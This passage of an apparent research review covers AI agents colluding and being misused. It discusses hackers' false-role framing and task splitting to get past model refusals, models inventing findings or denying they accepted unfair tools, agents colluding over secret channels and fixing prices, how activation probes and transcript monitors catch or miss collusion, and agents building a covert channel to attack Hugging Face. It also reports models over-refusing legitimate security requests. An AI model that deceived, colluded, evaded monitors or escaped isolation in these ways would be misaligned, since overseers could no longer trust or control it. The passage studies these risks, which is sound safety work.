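Making harmless parts available together does not seem to be enough to make them dangerous. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) tested pairs of skills (add-ons that extend what an agent can do) that were safe separately but might combine into something harmful. Six models were asked outright for the harmful action, and they complied most often when they had no skills installed, so the request mattered rather than the combination. GTG-1002's agents also needed an outside plan to put their pieces together.

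### Whether the false role mattered

The hackers used the false role and the division of labour together, so it is unclear from the campaign how much each contributed. In Kothamasu and colleagues' experiment, dividing the labour apparently worked without any story about who was asking.

Evidence is mixed on whether the role alone makes models comply. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports no lasting refusals in 400 runs in which four models were given the role of authorised security testers. But there were no runs without the role for comparison, so the models might have complied anyway.

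Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, found nearly the opposite. They analysed 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as a sign of trickery.

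Students may have mentioned being authorised more often when a request sounded alarming. To check, the researchers removed the claims of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7% on the same tasks. They describe this as rephrasing the refused requests, and if they reran only those, the rate could hardly have risen. The models were also from 2024 and answered single messages.

Claiming to have permission does not always make a model comply. An agent whose job description and tasks all fit security testing has more reason to believe such a claim than a chatbot given one unexplained assurance, but none of these studies compares the two directly.

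### Invented findings and missing evidence

Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings during the campaign and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Graham added that the attacks used no fundamentally new techniques and could not proceed without human decisions.

Anthropic says the operators had to check every claimed result carefully because Claude invented some findings. This is hard to reconcile with an example in the same report, in which Claude works for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Either the operators checked less than they needed to, or the example leaves out much of the checking.

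Security researchers complained mainly about what the report omitted. Investigators who describe a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, such as traces of the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers, but Anthropic published none. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can use such indicators to check whether the same attackers have hit them. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, wrote that the techniques were all off the shelf and that "there's nothing in the report" usable as intelligence. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, another researcher called the whole thing "marketing guff", and Anthropic did not answer a request for technical information.

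*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* adds that a few successes among dozens of attempts undercut the claim of a dangerous new capability. This objection is weaker, because a handful of break-ins at well-defended organisations might be a good result for one operator, and nobody has given a human team's success rate for comparison.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. Graham told Congress the same and gave some of the reasons for blaming China: the hackers' network infrastructure, their choice of targets, and their working hours, which matched Chinese office hours and included breaks for lunch and national holidays. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

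Indicators would help to confirm that the break-ins happened, but not what the agents had been told. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, made a more useful complaint on that point. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but asked for prompts, code samples and failures, and for how often humans had to step in. Anthropic has also not said how often Claude refused, or whether the agents refused more without the false role. Its claim that each task looked innocent is plausible given Kothamasu and colleagues' results, but outsiders cannot check it.

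Anthropic's next report on misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time it published indicators of compromise, as Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. In most of the operations, teams of AI agents carried out or coordinated the work, often with people only overseeing them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such teams are among criminals.

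## Agents offered a secret channel or an unfair tool

In two studies from 2026, researchers gave agents an ordinary task or a game, added a means of working together in secret, and watched whether the agents used it at the others' expense. The researchers did not lie to the agents about the purpose of the work, as the hackers behind GTG-1002 did, or openly assign a criminal purpose, as in the fraud experiments.

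### Sharing out a team's work

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura and colleagues use regret to measure collusion in teams that are supposed to cooperate. In the software task, each agent represents an engineer and claims at most one ticket (a small job, such as testing or reviewing code). An agent knows its own skills and free hours but not its colleagues'. The team gains points for finishing tickets, especially urgent ones, and loses points when agents take unsuitable work or two of them claim the same ticket. In the hospital task, agents run departments that schedule patients, while another agent, the provisioner, moves supplies around. In the third task, agents schedule meetings.

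The agents post messages in turn, then commit to their actions. Each should maximise the team's total reward F. A coalition may also pursue an objective F꜀ of its own, so Nakamura and colleagues describe a member's goal as a blend of the two:

(1 − λ)F + λF꜀

At λ = 0 the agent works only for the team, and at λ = 1 only for the coalition. The agents don't calculate λ; the researchers use it to separate what a prompt asks for from what agents do. They call collusion emergent if the prompt sets λ to zero but the agents behave as if it were higher.

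### Regret and coalition advantage

Let x be the list of every agent's choice and x* the best such list. The team's regret is

regret = F(x*) − F(x).

This measures the damage but not who gained from it. For that, the study computes a regret for each agent i, which is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn:

δᵢ = max rᵢ(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(x).

Here rᵢ is the agent's own share of the reward, x′ᵢ is any choice it could make, and x₋ᵢ is what everyone else chose. The coalition advantage is the mean δ of agents outside the coalition minus the mean δ of those in it.

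Suppose that four agents share out tickets, that A and B form a coalition, and that the best possible total is 30 points.

| Agent | Earned | Most it could have earned | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (coalition) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B (coalition) | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The team earned 24 points, so its regret is 6. The mean δ is 0.5 for the coalition and 4 for the outsiders, which gives a coalition advantage of 3.5.

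The coalition advantage holds everyone else's choices fixed, so it can miss the harm those choices cause. If A and B had taken all the good tickets, and C and D had then chosen as well as they could from the poor ones, C and D would have no regret. The coalition advantage would be −0.5, even though C and D had done badly.

GPT-5.4 scored the agents' messages for evidence of collusion, from 0 (none) to 5. Three people also rated 36 of the transcripts, and the model's scores agreed with their consensus about as well as a single human rater's did. However, the people agreed only moderately with one another on the harder questions, such as whether an agent was planning to manipulate others.

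### A private channel and no instructions

The main experiment compared a team with one public channel to the same team with an added private channel between two randomly chosen agents. The prompts were otherwise identical and contained no hint that the private channel was for colluding. Nakamura and colleagues ran each of 19 models on ten random versions of the problem.

The private channel raised the average score for collusive language by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised the average coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval (−0.52 to 1.19) includes zero, so the channel may have had no effect on actions.

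The paper says most of the models showed a propensity to collude under this test. The evidence from their actions is that 11 of the 19 models had a higher coalition advantage with the channel. If the channel made no difference, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. When the prompt told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 of the 19, which would happen by chance about once in a hundred tries. The test can therefore evidently detect collusion in actions, but it found very little without that instruction.

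Evidence on individual models is weak. Only GPT-4.1-mini had a statistically significant gain in actions, of 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues rightly call this exploratory. They picked the model because it had scored high in the first ten runs, and the 50 runs behind the new figure seem to include those ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5's messages looked more collusive with the channel, perhaps because it wrote at length and readily sought to coordinate, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was terse and its score didn't change. Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistently low coalition advantage, even when its prompt told it to favour its partner. Larger models generally showed less unprompted collusion in their actions than smaller ones.

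Even the rise in collusive language could have an innocent explanation. In one of the paper's examples, an agent uses the private channel to claim a job that suits it and suggests a different one to its partner so that they don't duplicate work, which a good colleague would also do in public. The pair with the private channel also had more room to talk than the control pair, so the comparison mixes the effect of secrecy with the effect of extra communication. Giving the control pair a second channel that everyone could read would have separated these effects.

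### Collusion on paper

Sometimes agents agree on a plan that would favour them and then choose actions that don't carry it out. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". In an illustration set in a school, one agent suggests pranking the teacher, its partner promises support, and both then make posters instead. In other cases, the messages look harmless but the actions favour the pair. Across the 19 models, how collusive the messages looked did not correlate significantly with how much the pair gained.

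Two agents running on Kimi K2, an open model, were told to collude but gained little from it. Their colleagues might have taken the best tickets before them, so the researchers let the colluders choose first. They still gained no significant advantage, although better choices were available, and the paper concludes that they failed to coordinate. Reluctance to collude would produce much the same result. In *PsySafe*, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo described themselves as villains but mostly declined to act like villains. Kimi's agents may similarly have agreed to a plan in conversation and then returned to the team's task. Nobody has tested whether they failed to coordinate or were reluctant to collude.

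Either way, a monitor that reads only messages will raise some alarms over plans that come to nothing.

### What helped coalitions that had instructions

In the hospital task, the researchers varied the coalition's goal and its members. As in ChatDev, an agent's place in the workflow mattered a great deal, and coalitions that included the provisioner achieved their goals most reliably. When told to wreck the team's work even if their own results suffered, coalitions with the provisioner raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30, where 0 is the best result. Coalitions of department agents with the same goal raised it to between 0.07 and 0.20.

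Coalitions that included the provisioner and aimed to enrich themselves usually gained an advantage while the team's regret stayed at its normal level, between 0.04 and 0.09, so an operator who watched only the team's results would not have noticed.

The study also tested three ways for colluders to persuade their colleagues in the software task: presenting poor choices as helpful, claiming authority, and trading favours. It reports that persuasion significantly lowered the coalition's regret in most networks, but its averages don't support this. Across three models, three communication networks and three tactics, the coalition's regret was lower than the control's in 13 of 27 combinations and higher in 14. Persuasion helped more consistently in the star network, lowering regret in seven of nine combinations, but each average covers only five runs, so even this could be luck. Colluders sometimes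 hurt themselves by all pushing for the same ticket. In another test, agents simply told to maximise the coalition's reward gained more than agents given detailed encouragement to deceive.

In the meeting task, several agents running on GPT-4.1-mini repeated one false claim about a colleague's availability. Belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of liars. When each liar instead lied about a different colleague, the lies did more damage to the schedule, but fewer agents believed them, especially in networks where honest agents could easily check with each other.

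Two simple defences worked well. A monitor that read the private channel and reported any scheming to the whole team cut the coalition advantage of GPT-5.4-mini agents from 3.80 to 0.42. Giving everyone an accurate record of the victim's availability cut acceptance of the false claim from 8 in 40 cases to none. The scheming was easy to detect, though, because these agents had instructions to collude and discussed it in plain language.

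### An offer described as unfair

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered a player in a four-player game a secret tool and told it that the tool was unfair to the others. Unlike Colosseum's agents, which were given their private channel without a choice, the player could refuse. If it accepted, it picked a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner accepted too. Refusing carried no penalty.

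One game was Liar's Bar, in which players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge faces a higher risk of elimination. In the other game, Cleanup, players gather apples from an orchard that stops producing when the river gets too dirty. They can clean the river, which benefits everybody, or freeze a neighbour for five steps. The tools were a private channel for the two partners and a private strategic hint.

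Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. They included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and every small open model. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time.

Many acceptances of the hint did not lead to an alliance, because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually chose Claude as their partner, and Claude declined every invitation. Only 3% of the hint offers made to GPT-4.1 and 5% of those made to DeepSeek-R1 ended in an active alliance.

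Zeng and Rudzicz then read 40 explanations that GPT-4.1 gave for accepting the tools and 40 that Claude gave for refusing them. Both models often acknowledged that the tools were unfair. GPT-4.1 cited the strategic benefit as its reason for accepting, and Claude cited fairness as its reason for refusing.

The instruction to win explains part of GPT-4.1's behaviour. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint 14% of the time, down from 100%, but still always accepted the channel. In a separate sample of 20 offers under this condition, it refused 18 times and mentioned fairness every time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hint and 68% for the channel. Gemini and the open models did not become more reluctant.

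### What the wording changed

Zeng and Rudzicz wrote six versions of the offer. The table gives some models' acceptance rates as percentages, with the channel first and the hint second.

| Wording of the offer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 100, 98 | 0, 0 |
| Neutral | 100, 100 | 58, 90 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 49 |
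| No mention of the game's designer | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 52, 100 | 96, 100 | 0, 0 |
| No unfairness label | 100, 100 | 0, 86 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| Ethical concerns raised | 62, 55 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 16 | 0, 0 |
| Ethical concerns and penalties | 33, 35 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The neutral version still described private, exclusive access, but dropped the unfairness label and the adversarial language. Both models that had refused now accepted, and Claude took the channel every time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, responded to the wording in the same way. When only their public report was visible, some of them also denied having accepted, even though their acceptance was on record.

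Removing the unfairness label by itself had much less effect. Claude still refused everything, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted the hint but refused the channel. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted the channel less often than before, with its rate falling from 100% to 19%. The rest of the adversarial language must therefore matter a lot, and models do not simply refuse whatever an offer calls unfair.

Raising ethical concerns in the offer made nearly all the larger models less likely to accept the secret channel, but the effect was weaker when models were pressured with repeated offers. GPT-4.1's acceptance then fell only to 40%. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 had accepted the channel 0% and 3% of the time when a single offer raised the concerns, but they kept accepting it under repeated offers.

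Percentages like these can look more precise than they are. A model usually gives the same answer to the same prompt, so 500 repetitions of one offer measure its general willingness little better than a few would. The number of different wordings, which was six here, matters more.

### What the tools did to the games

Zeng and Rudzicz ran whole series of games with four small open models to see what happens after agents accept such an offer. In Liar's Bar, the private channel cut the partners' rate of challenging other players' claims from 97.6% to 30.7%. They bluffed only slightly more often, but their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game. About three quarters of their 1,869 private messages contained a pact not to challenge each other, and about four fifths revealed their cards.

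In Cleanup, the other players almost stopped cleaning and freezing once a tool was active, presumably because the partners kept them frozen. The study measures the resulting inequality with

E = 1 − Σ|Wᵢ − Wⱼ| / (2n ΣWᵢ),

where Wᵢ is player i's total score, n is the number of players, and the first sum runs over all pairs in both orders. Equal scores give 1. If two of four players shared everything and the others got nothing, E would be 0.5. Final equality in Cleanup was 0.937 without a tool, 0.786 with the hint and 0.670 with the channel.

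The channel results are more informative because the partners worked out their own pacts. In Liar's Bar, the hint included an instruction that the partners not challenge each other, so agents that used it were partly doing as instructed.

### A disposition or an invitation to play

Bluffing in a card game is not dishonest in the way that lying to a customer is, and a player who accepts an advantage from the game's designer may reasonably think the rules allow it. On this view, the acceptance rates show how models play games but are weak evidence of what they would do at work.

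Some of the results support the objection. GPT-4.1 accepted the channel only about half as often when the offer did not come from the designer, and it mostly refused the hint when nobody had told it to win. Colosseum's results also fit the objection, since its agents were doing office work with colleagues rather than rivals, and the private channel barely changed their behavior. But the two studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

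Zeng and Rudzicz defend games as a setting in which the incentives are known and the consequences are visible. They also found that most models kept accepting offers without an instruction to maximise their score, and that most did so when the designer was no longer part of the offer. As a control, they offered tools that were openly available to all players on equal terms, to check whether models simply accept or reject everything. Qwen2.5-72B accepted these tools every time, which suggests that its refusals had something to do with unfairness. Claude refused the fair tools too, so its refusal of every unfair offer is weaker evidence of a commitment to fair play than it first appears.

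Another control used the neutral wording to offer harmless tools for analysis and guidance. Claude and Qwen2.5-72B accepted those 0% to 37% of the time, and the collusive tools 49% to 100% of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that the two models were not simply accepting every offer. That is true, but it is odd that they accepted a private advantage more often than a harmless aid, and odder still that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fair tools every time under another wording. Small differences in wording seem to have a large effect on whether a model accepts an offer.

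An agent that accepts a tool after learning that it is unfair has at least put winning ahead of the stated harm. Accepting the neutrally worded offer is weaker evidence that an agent is willing to cheat, because the agent may not have recognised any harm. But even if every model in the study was only treating the task as a game, accepting the neutral offer shows a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Someone who wants agents to collude doesn't have to label the offer as unfair.

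In a stronger test of disposition, another agent would make the same offer in a task like Colosseum's ticket task, and the loss would fall on someone outside the exercise. The researchers would also need to check whether the model had identified the situation as a test. Zeng and Rudzicz list perceived observation as a topic for future work.

### Reading collusion from activations

Colosseum's monitor succeeded because the colluders stated their plans explicitly. Agents can also hide messages in text that looks ordinary, and a monitor that reads transcripts may miss them. Rose and colleagues therefore examined the models' internal activations. Their detectors start with a probe, a simple classifier that turns one agent's activations into a suspicion score.

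Combining the scores is harder than it sounds, because nobody knows in advance which agents are colluding. A team of n agents contains 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, which is 57 groups for a team of six. One method asks which single group would best explain the scores. Another averages over all the groups:

Λ = Σ π(G) · p_G(X) / p₀(X).

Here X is the set of scores, p₀(X) is how likely those scores would be in an honest team, p_G(X) is how likely they would be if group G were colluding, and π(G) is the weight given to that group. A large Λ is evidence of collusion somewhere in the team, but it doesn't necessarily identify which agents are colluding. Which method works best probably depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signal from each one is. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, and none of theirs performed best on every task.

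The researchers trained the probes on committee discussions, using 50 scenarios from 17 fields, and tested them without retraining on six other kinds of task, such as sabotaged code review and slanted news. They also tested the probes on a blackjack game in which colluders signalled to each other in public. Accuracy here is usually measured as the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen colluding team higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. In blackjack, the best detector for each of four open models scored 0.99 to 1.00. By contrast, Claude Sonnet, which read the transcripts along with examples from the probes' training data, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

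Those near-perfect scores come from the detector that did best on each model, but an operator would have to choose a detector beforehand. The scores also measure how well a detector ranks teams, while an operator has to pick a threshold for raising the alarm. A threshold can fail even when the ranking is good. Rose and colleagues report that in a follow-up study, Das and colleagues (2026) told colluding agents they were being monitored. The probes still ranked the teams about as well, but the share of colluders above a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

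Monitoring a live team requires repeated checks, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. The paper adapts a method that starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it by the new evidence at each step. If the running product does not grow on average in an honest team, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An operator who will accept a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole run can therefore wait until the product reaches 20 before raising an alarm. Confirming real collusion takes longer with this method than with a single test at a time fixed in advance.

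Like activation capping, these detectors require access to the model's internals. A more basic limitation is that they perform worse on uninstructed collusion. Training the probes on it would be the obvious remedy, but examples are harder to produce on demand. In Colosseum, for example, a private channel alone did not reliably get agents to act on what they had discussed.

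## Pricing agents that fix prices without being told to

Zeng and Rudzicz's players cheated with a secret tool they were offered, but sellers in a market may not need one. In several experiments, researchers gave agents the ordinary job of selling something at a profit, and some of the agents kept prices high together, either by agreeing to or by watching one another.

### When it pays to hold a price

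Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per unit of a product, and each of 30 customers buys one unit from whichever seller is cheapest. If prices tie, the sellers share the customers equally. Economists call this kind of game Bertrand competition. If all three charge 15, each serves 10 customers and earns 10 × (15 − 10) = 50 a round. If one seller cuts its price to 14, it takes all 30 customers and earns 30 × (14 − 10) = 120. But its rivals can then undercut it in turn, until the price falls to cost and nobody makes a profit.

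Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on the future. Let δ be the chance that there will be another round. A seller that holds its price can expect 50 + 50δ + 50δ² + …, or 50/(1 − δ) in total, while one that cuts gets 120 once and then nothing. Holding therefore pays if

50/(1 − δ) ≥ 120, or δ ≥ 7/12,

which is about 58%.

A weaker response from rivals makes cutting more attractive. If they only match the price of 14, the seller that cut first still earns 40 in every later round, and holding pays only if δ is at least 87.5%. Extra sellers also make holding harder. With eight sellers sharing the same 30 customers, each earns only 18.75 at a price of 15, so δ must be at least 84% even if a cut sets off a full price war. If everyone knows which round is last, in theory no seller should hold the price. No seller has a reason to hold in the last round, so none has a reason to hold in the round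 before, and so on back to the first.

Tacit collusion can arise without the sellers talking to each other. Each only has to expect that the others will hold the price until somebody cuts it.

### Sellers that could send messages

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment from August with almost the same game. Between three and eight agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and also proposed dividing the market by coordinating which niches each seller covered.

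When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but did not report the prices. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because three sellers whose price war had driven prices down to 10.01 would also match to the penny. Anthropic also didn't report which models played this game or how many times, so the experiment is better evidence that such agreements can happen than of how common they are.

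*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used an auction instead. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. Buyers submitted bids, sellers submitted asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint. The agents could send messages, but their prompts did not suggest coordinating.

Sellers often proposed minimum asking prices, and Grok 4, o4-mini and GPT-4o each suggested taking turns. One seller would ask slightly less than its partner and win the good trade, and the partner would win the next one. GPT-4o, for example, offered to ask 70 while its partner asked 71, and then to swap. The post also describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as proposing a rotation, but the Gemini messages it quotes set an order for only one round.

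OpenAI's o3 read the game logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality out of 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4. But o3 was one of the 13 models tested, and the post describes no human check on its scores. A model that wrote more messages could also score higher than one that wrote fewer but did more to raise prices.

The judge also applied a broad definition of collusion. In some games, sellers could not message other sellers, and every example the post gives from those games has a seller and a buyer arranging a trade in advance. In one, the seller would ask 40 and the buyer would bid 64, so they traded at 52. That might break the rules of a real exchange, but it is closer to haggling than to a cartel. The quoted messages are therefore better evidence than the percentages, because readers can judge the messages for themselves.

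Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a game very similar to the invented one in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, with three sellers, a cost of 10 and ten rounds. They counted a run as collusive if prices gradually rose or the winning price stayed at 15 or more. One of five runs was collusive with a basic prompt, none when the prompt also advised sellers to value long-term returns, and three when it combined that advice with a patient, reward-seeking persona.

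Huang and colleagues suggest that the persona made collusion more frequent, but five runs per prompt are too few to tell. If the last two prompts had the same effect, all three collusive runs would still fall under the same prompt about one time in six. Huang and colleagues also write in their summary that sellers drifted into collusion without explicit coordination channels, although every seller could broadcast a message to the others in each round.

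### Sellers that could only watch prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) is the earlier and more careful study. In it, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds with no way to communicate. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and nobody told it that its rival was a computer program. The products differed slightly, so the cheaper seller did not win every customer, and the competitive price was somewhat above cost.

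Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. In both, they asked the agent to pursue long-run profit. In one they added that it should not do anything to undermine profitability, and in the other that a lower price usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to monopoly levels. In a later revision of the paper, they report that the findings hold for GPT-5.2.

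To find out why, the researchers reset finished runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more, by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. When they inserted sentences about undercutting in the same way, prices fell by about the same amount. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, which might have affected the price, but prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the plan evidently mattered.

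The agents also mildly punished each other for cutting prices. With the profit-focused prompt, a rival's price cut of 1 was associated with a cut of about 0.10 in the next round, compared with only 0.02 with the other prompt.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested the harsher market in which the cheapest seller takes every customer. Most standard learning algorithms ended up pricing near cost. Language models that received the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Other language models received a summary of past results and chose a spread of prices for 25 rounds at a time. When two of these competed, prices moved towards the competitive level. The information a firm gives a model and the way it has the model set prices may therefore matter as much as which model it buys.

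### What the seller's role contributes

None of these sellers had a harmful role. Tian and colleagues had to rewrite ChatDev's roles to produce harm, but an agent assigned to seek profit as a seller can harm customers without any such change, because keeping the price high is more profitable when the game is long enough.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* has the clearest evidence that the assigned aim affects prices. Two sellers running on DeepSeek-R1 charged about 22% more than the competitive price when prompted to maximise long-run profit, and roughly the competitive price when prompted to care only about immediate profit. The calculation with δ would predict this difference.

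The auction prompt may also have discouraged agents from considering whether a deal was legal, because it told each one that it was solely an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks. The post reports no games without that line.

A role that rewards collusion may also explain why these agents colluded more readily than Colosseum's engineers, who shared a goal. A direct test would keep the market the same and give some sellers a different aim, such as supplying as many customers as possible without losing money.

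Asking a model whether it would collude cannot replace such a test. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

### Agreement, or the same answer several times

Copies of one model may also settle on the same high price independently, without any understanding between them.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, comes closest to testing this. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds without communicating, and each ran on a cheap model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Lee ran 20 markets for each of 11 combinations of models and measured collusion by

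Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

so that 0 is the competitive result and 1 is the monopoly result.

Some of the matching prices look very much like a result of the sellers running on the same model. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at exactly 3.00, and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, although the monopoly price was 2.05 and each seller was earning less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but sellers that had worked out a profitable agreement would have chosen a lower price.

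Bichler and colleagues found an even clearer example in UCB, a standard algorithm that learns only from its own profits and ignores its rival's price. Prices stayed near the ceiling when two copies of UCB competed, but were much lower when UCB faced a different algorithm. UCB cannot intend to collude, so the most likely explanation is that the two copies moved their prices together because they followed the same rule.

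Similarity does not seem to be the whole explanation, because mixing models did not clearly make Lee's markets more competitive. The average Δ was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in same-model ones, a difference that could easily be chance. A market of two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, higher than the all-Gemini market (0.72) and the all-Claude market (0.79). Δ was only 0.02 in the market with one seller of each kind, but that market included the OpenAI model, whose prices kept drifting and unsettled most markets it was in. Mixing vendors is also an imperfect test of similarity, because different companies' models learn from much of the same text.

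The agents' similarity also cannot easily explain the auction's rotation schemes. Sellers that all reach the same answer would ask the same price, but in a rotation they must act differently in the same round and remember whose turn is next. The price floors that agents set in Anthropic's private channel are also agreements in the ordinary sense, even if the agents' similarity made them easier to reach.

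For sellers that only watch prices, the evidence is less clear. The threat of a price war was weak in Lee's markets. During the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices about half the time when a rival newly undercut them. After that, Gemini sellers did so only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. DeepSeek sellers took advantage of this by charging about six cents less than their Gemini rivals and earned more. Prices seem to have stayed high mainly because the sellers started high and then stopped adjusting, which requires neither an agreement nor identical models.

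Several tests would help to separate the explanations:

1. Ask each seller for a price before it has seen any rival. If the answers already agree, as Gemini's and Claude's did, the common price needs no agreement.
2. Hide rivals' prices from every seller. Prices that depend on mutual watching should fall, and prices that come from similarity should not. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* did half of this by giving one of two sellers less market data, and the markup fell from 22% to 7%. But this also made the two sellers less alike.
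3. Force one seller to cut its price. If the others punish it and later return to the high price, they are enforcing something.
4. Where sellers can send messages, delete the first proposal of a price floor and rerun the game from that round. Fish and colleagues' resets show that this is practical in a simulation.

Huang and colleagues' definition of tacit collusion requires that other sellers' responses deter a seller from cutting its price. Their experiment measured only how prices changed over time, so it did not test for this deterrence.

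Data from real markets can rarely show which explanation is right. For example, Lee cites evidence that German petrol stations' margins rose in two-station markets only when both stations had adopted pricing software, but either explanation would predict that result.

### Instructions and market rules that lowered prices

Warnings in a prompt have had mixed results. Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) repeated Fish and colleagues' game with DeepSeek-V3.1 and measured collusion on a price scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

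| Condition, with two sellers using the profit-focused prompt | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.57 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 |
| Hidden penalty that grows with overcharging | 0.08 |
| Third seller with random prices near the competitive level | −0.37 |

The third seller also took customers away from the other two, so part of its effect is ordinary competition. Each figure comes from seven runs with one model. With no intervention, the prompt that mentioned the benefits of undercutting gave an index of −0.17, so mentioning those benefits lowered prices more than warning the sellers about monitoring did.

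*Institutional AI* (2026) studied sellers that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. According to Lee, outside enforcement reduced collusion among them, but a ban written into the prompt did not. By contrast, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that sellers running on GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid colluding. Huang and colleagues write that warnings are often insufficient, but none of their three pricing prompts included a warning. The LessWrong post left testing an explicit ban for future work.

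Changing who competes can also reduce collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* varied the sellers in a market where they could not communicate, and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level. All the sellers were patient except where noted in the table.

| Sellers | Price increase (%) |
|---|---|
| Two | 22 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10 |
| Three | 36 |
| Four | 11 |
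| Five | 3 |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21 |
| One language model, one simple learning algorithm | 2 to 8 |

Five sellers could not sustain high prices in this study, while Anthropic reported collusion in groups of up to eight. The studies differ in other ways, but a private channel would plausibly help a larger group because its members can agree on a price directly instead of inferring one. A regulator that relied on the number of sellers to keep prices down would therefore also need to watch for ways their agents could communicate.

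## The agents that attacked Hugging Face together in July 2026

Anthropic's seller agents agreed on prices through a private channel that the researchers had given them. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI built their own channel, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them then attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Agents soon began to lead, recruit and veto, although nobody had assigned them these roles.

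Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses the agents' messages and chains of thought, the notes a model writes to itself as it works, to reconstruct how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The other account, OpenAI's technical report, has more on the break-in and on how OpenAI had trained the models.

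### Isolated agents with impossible tasks

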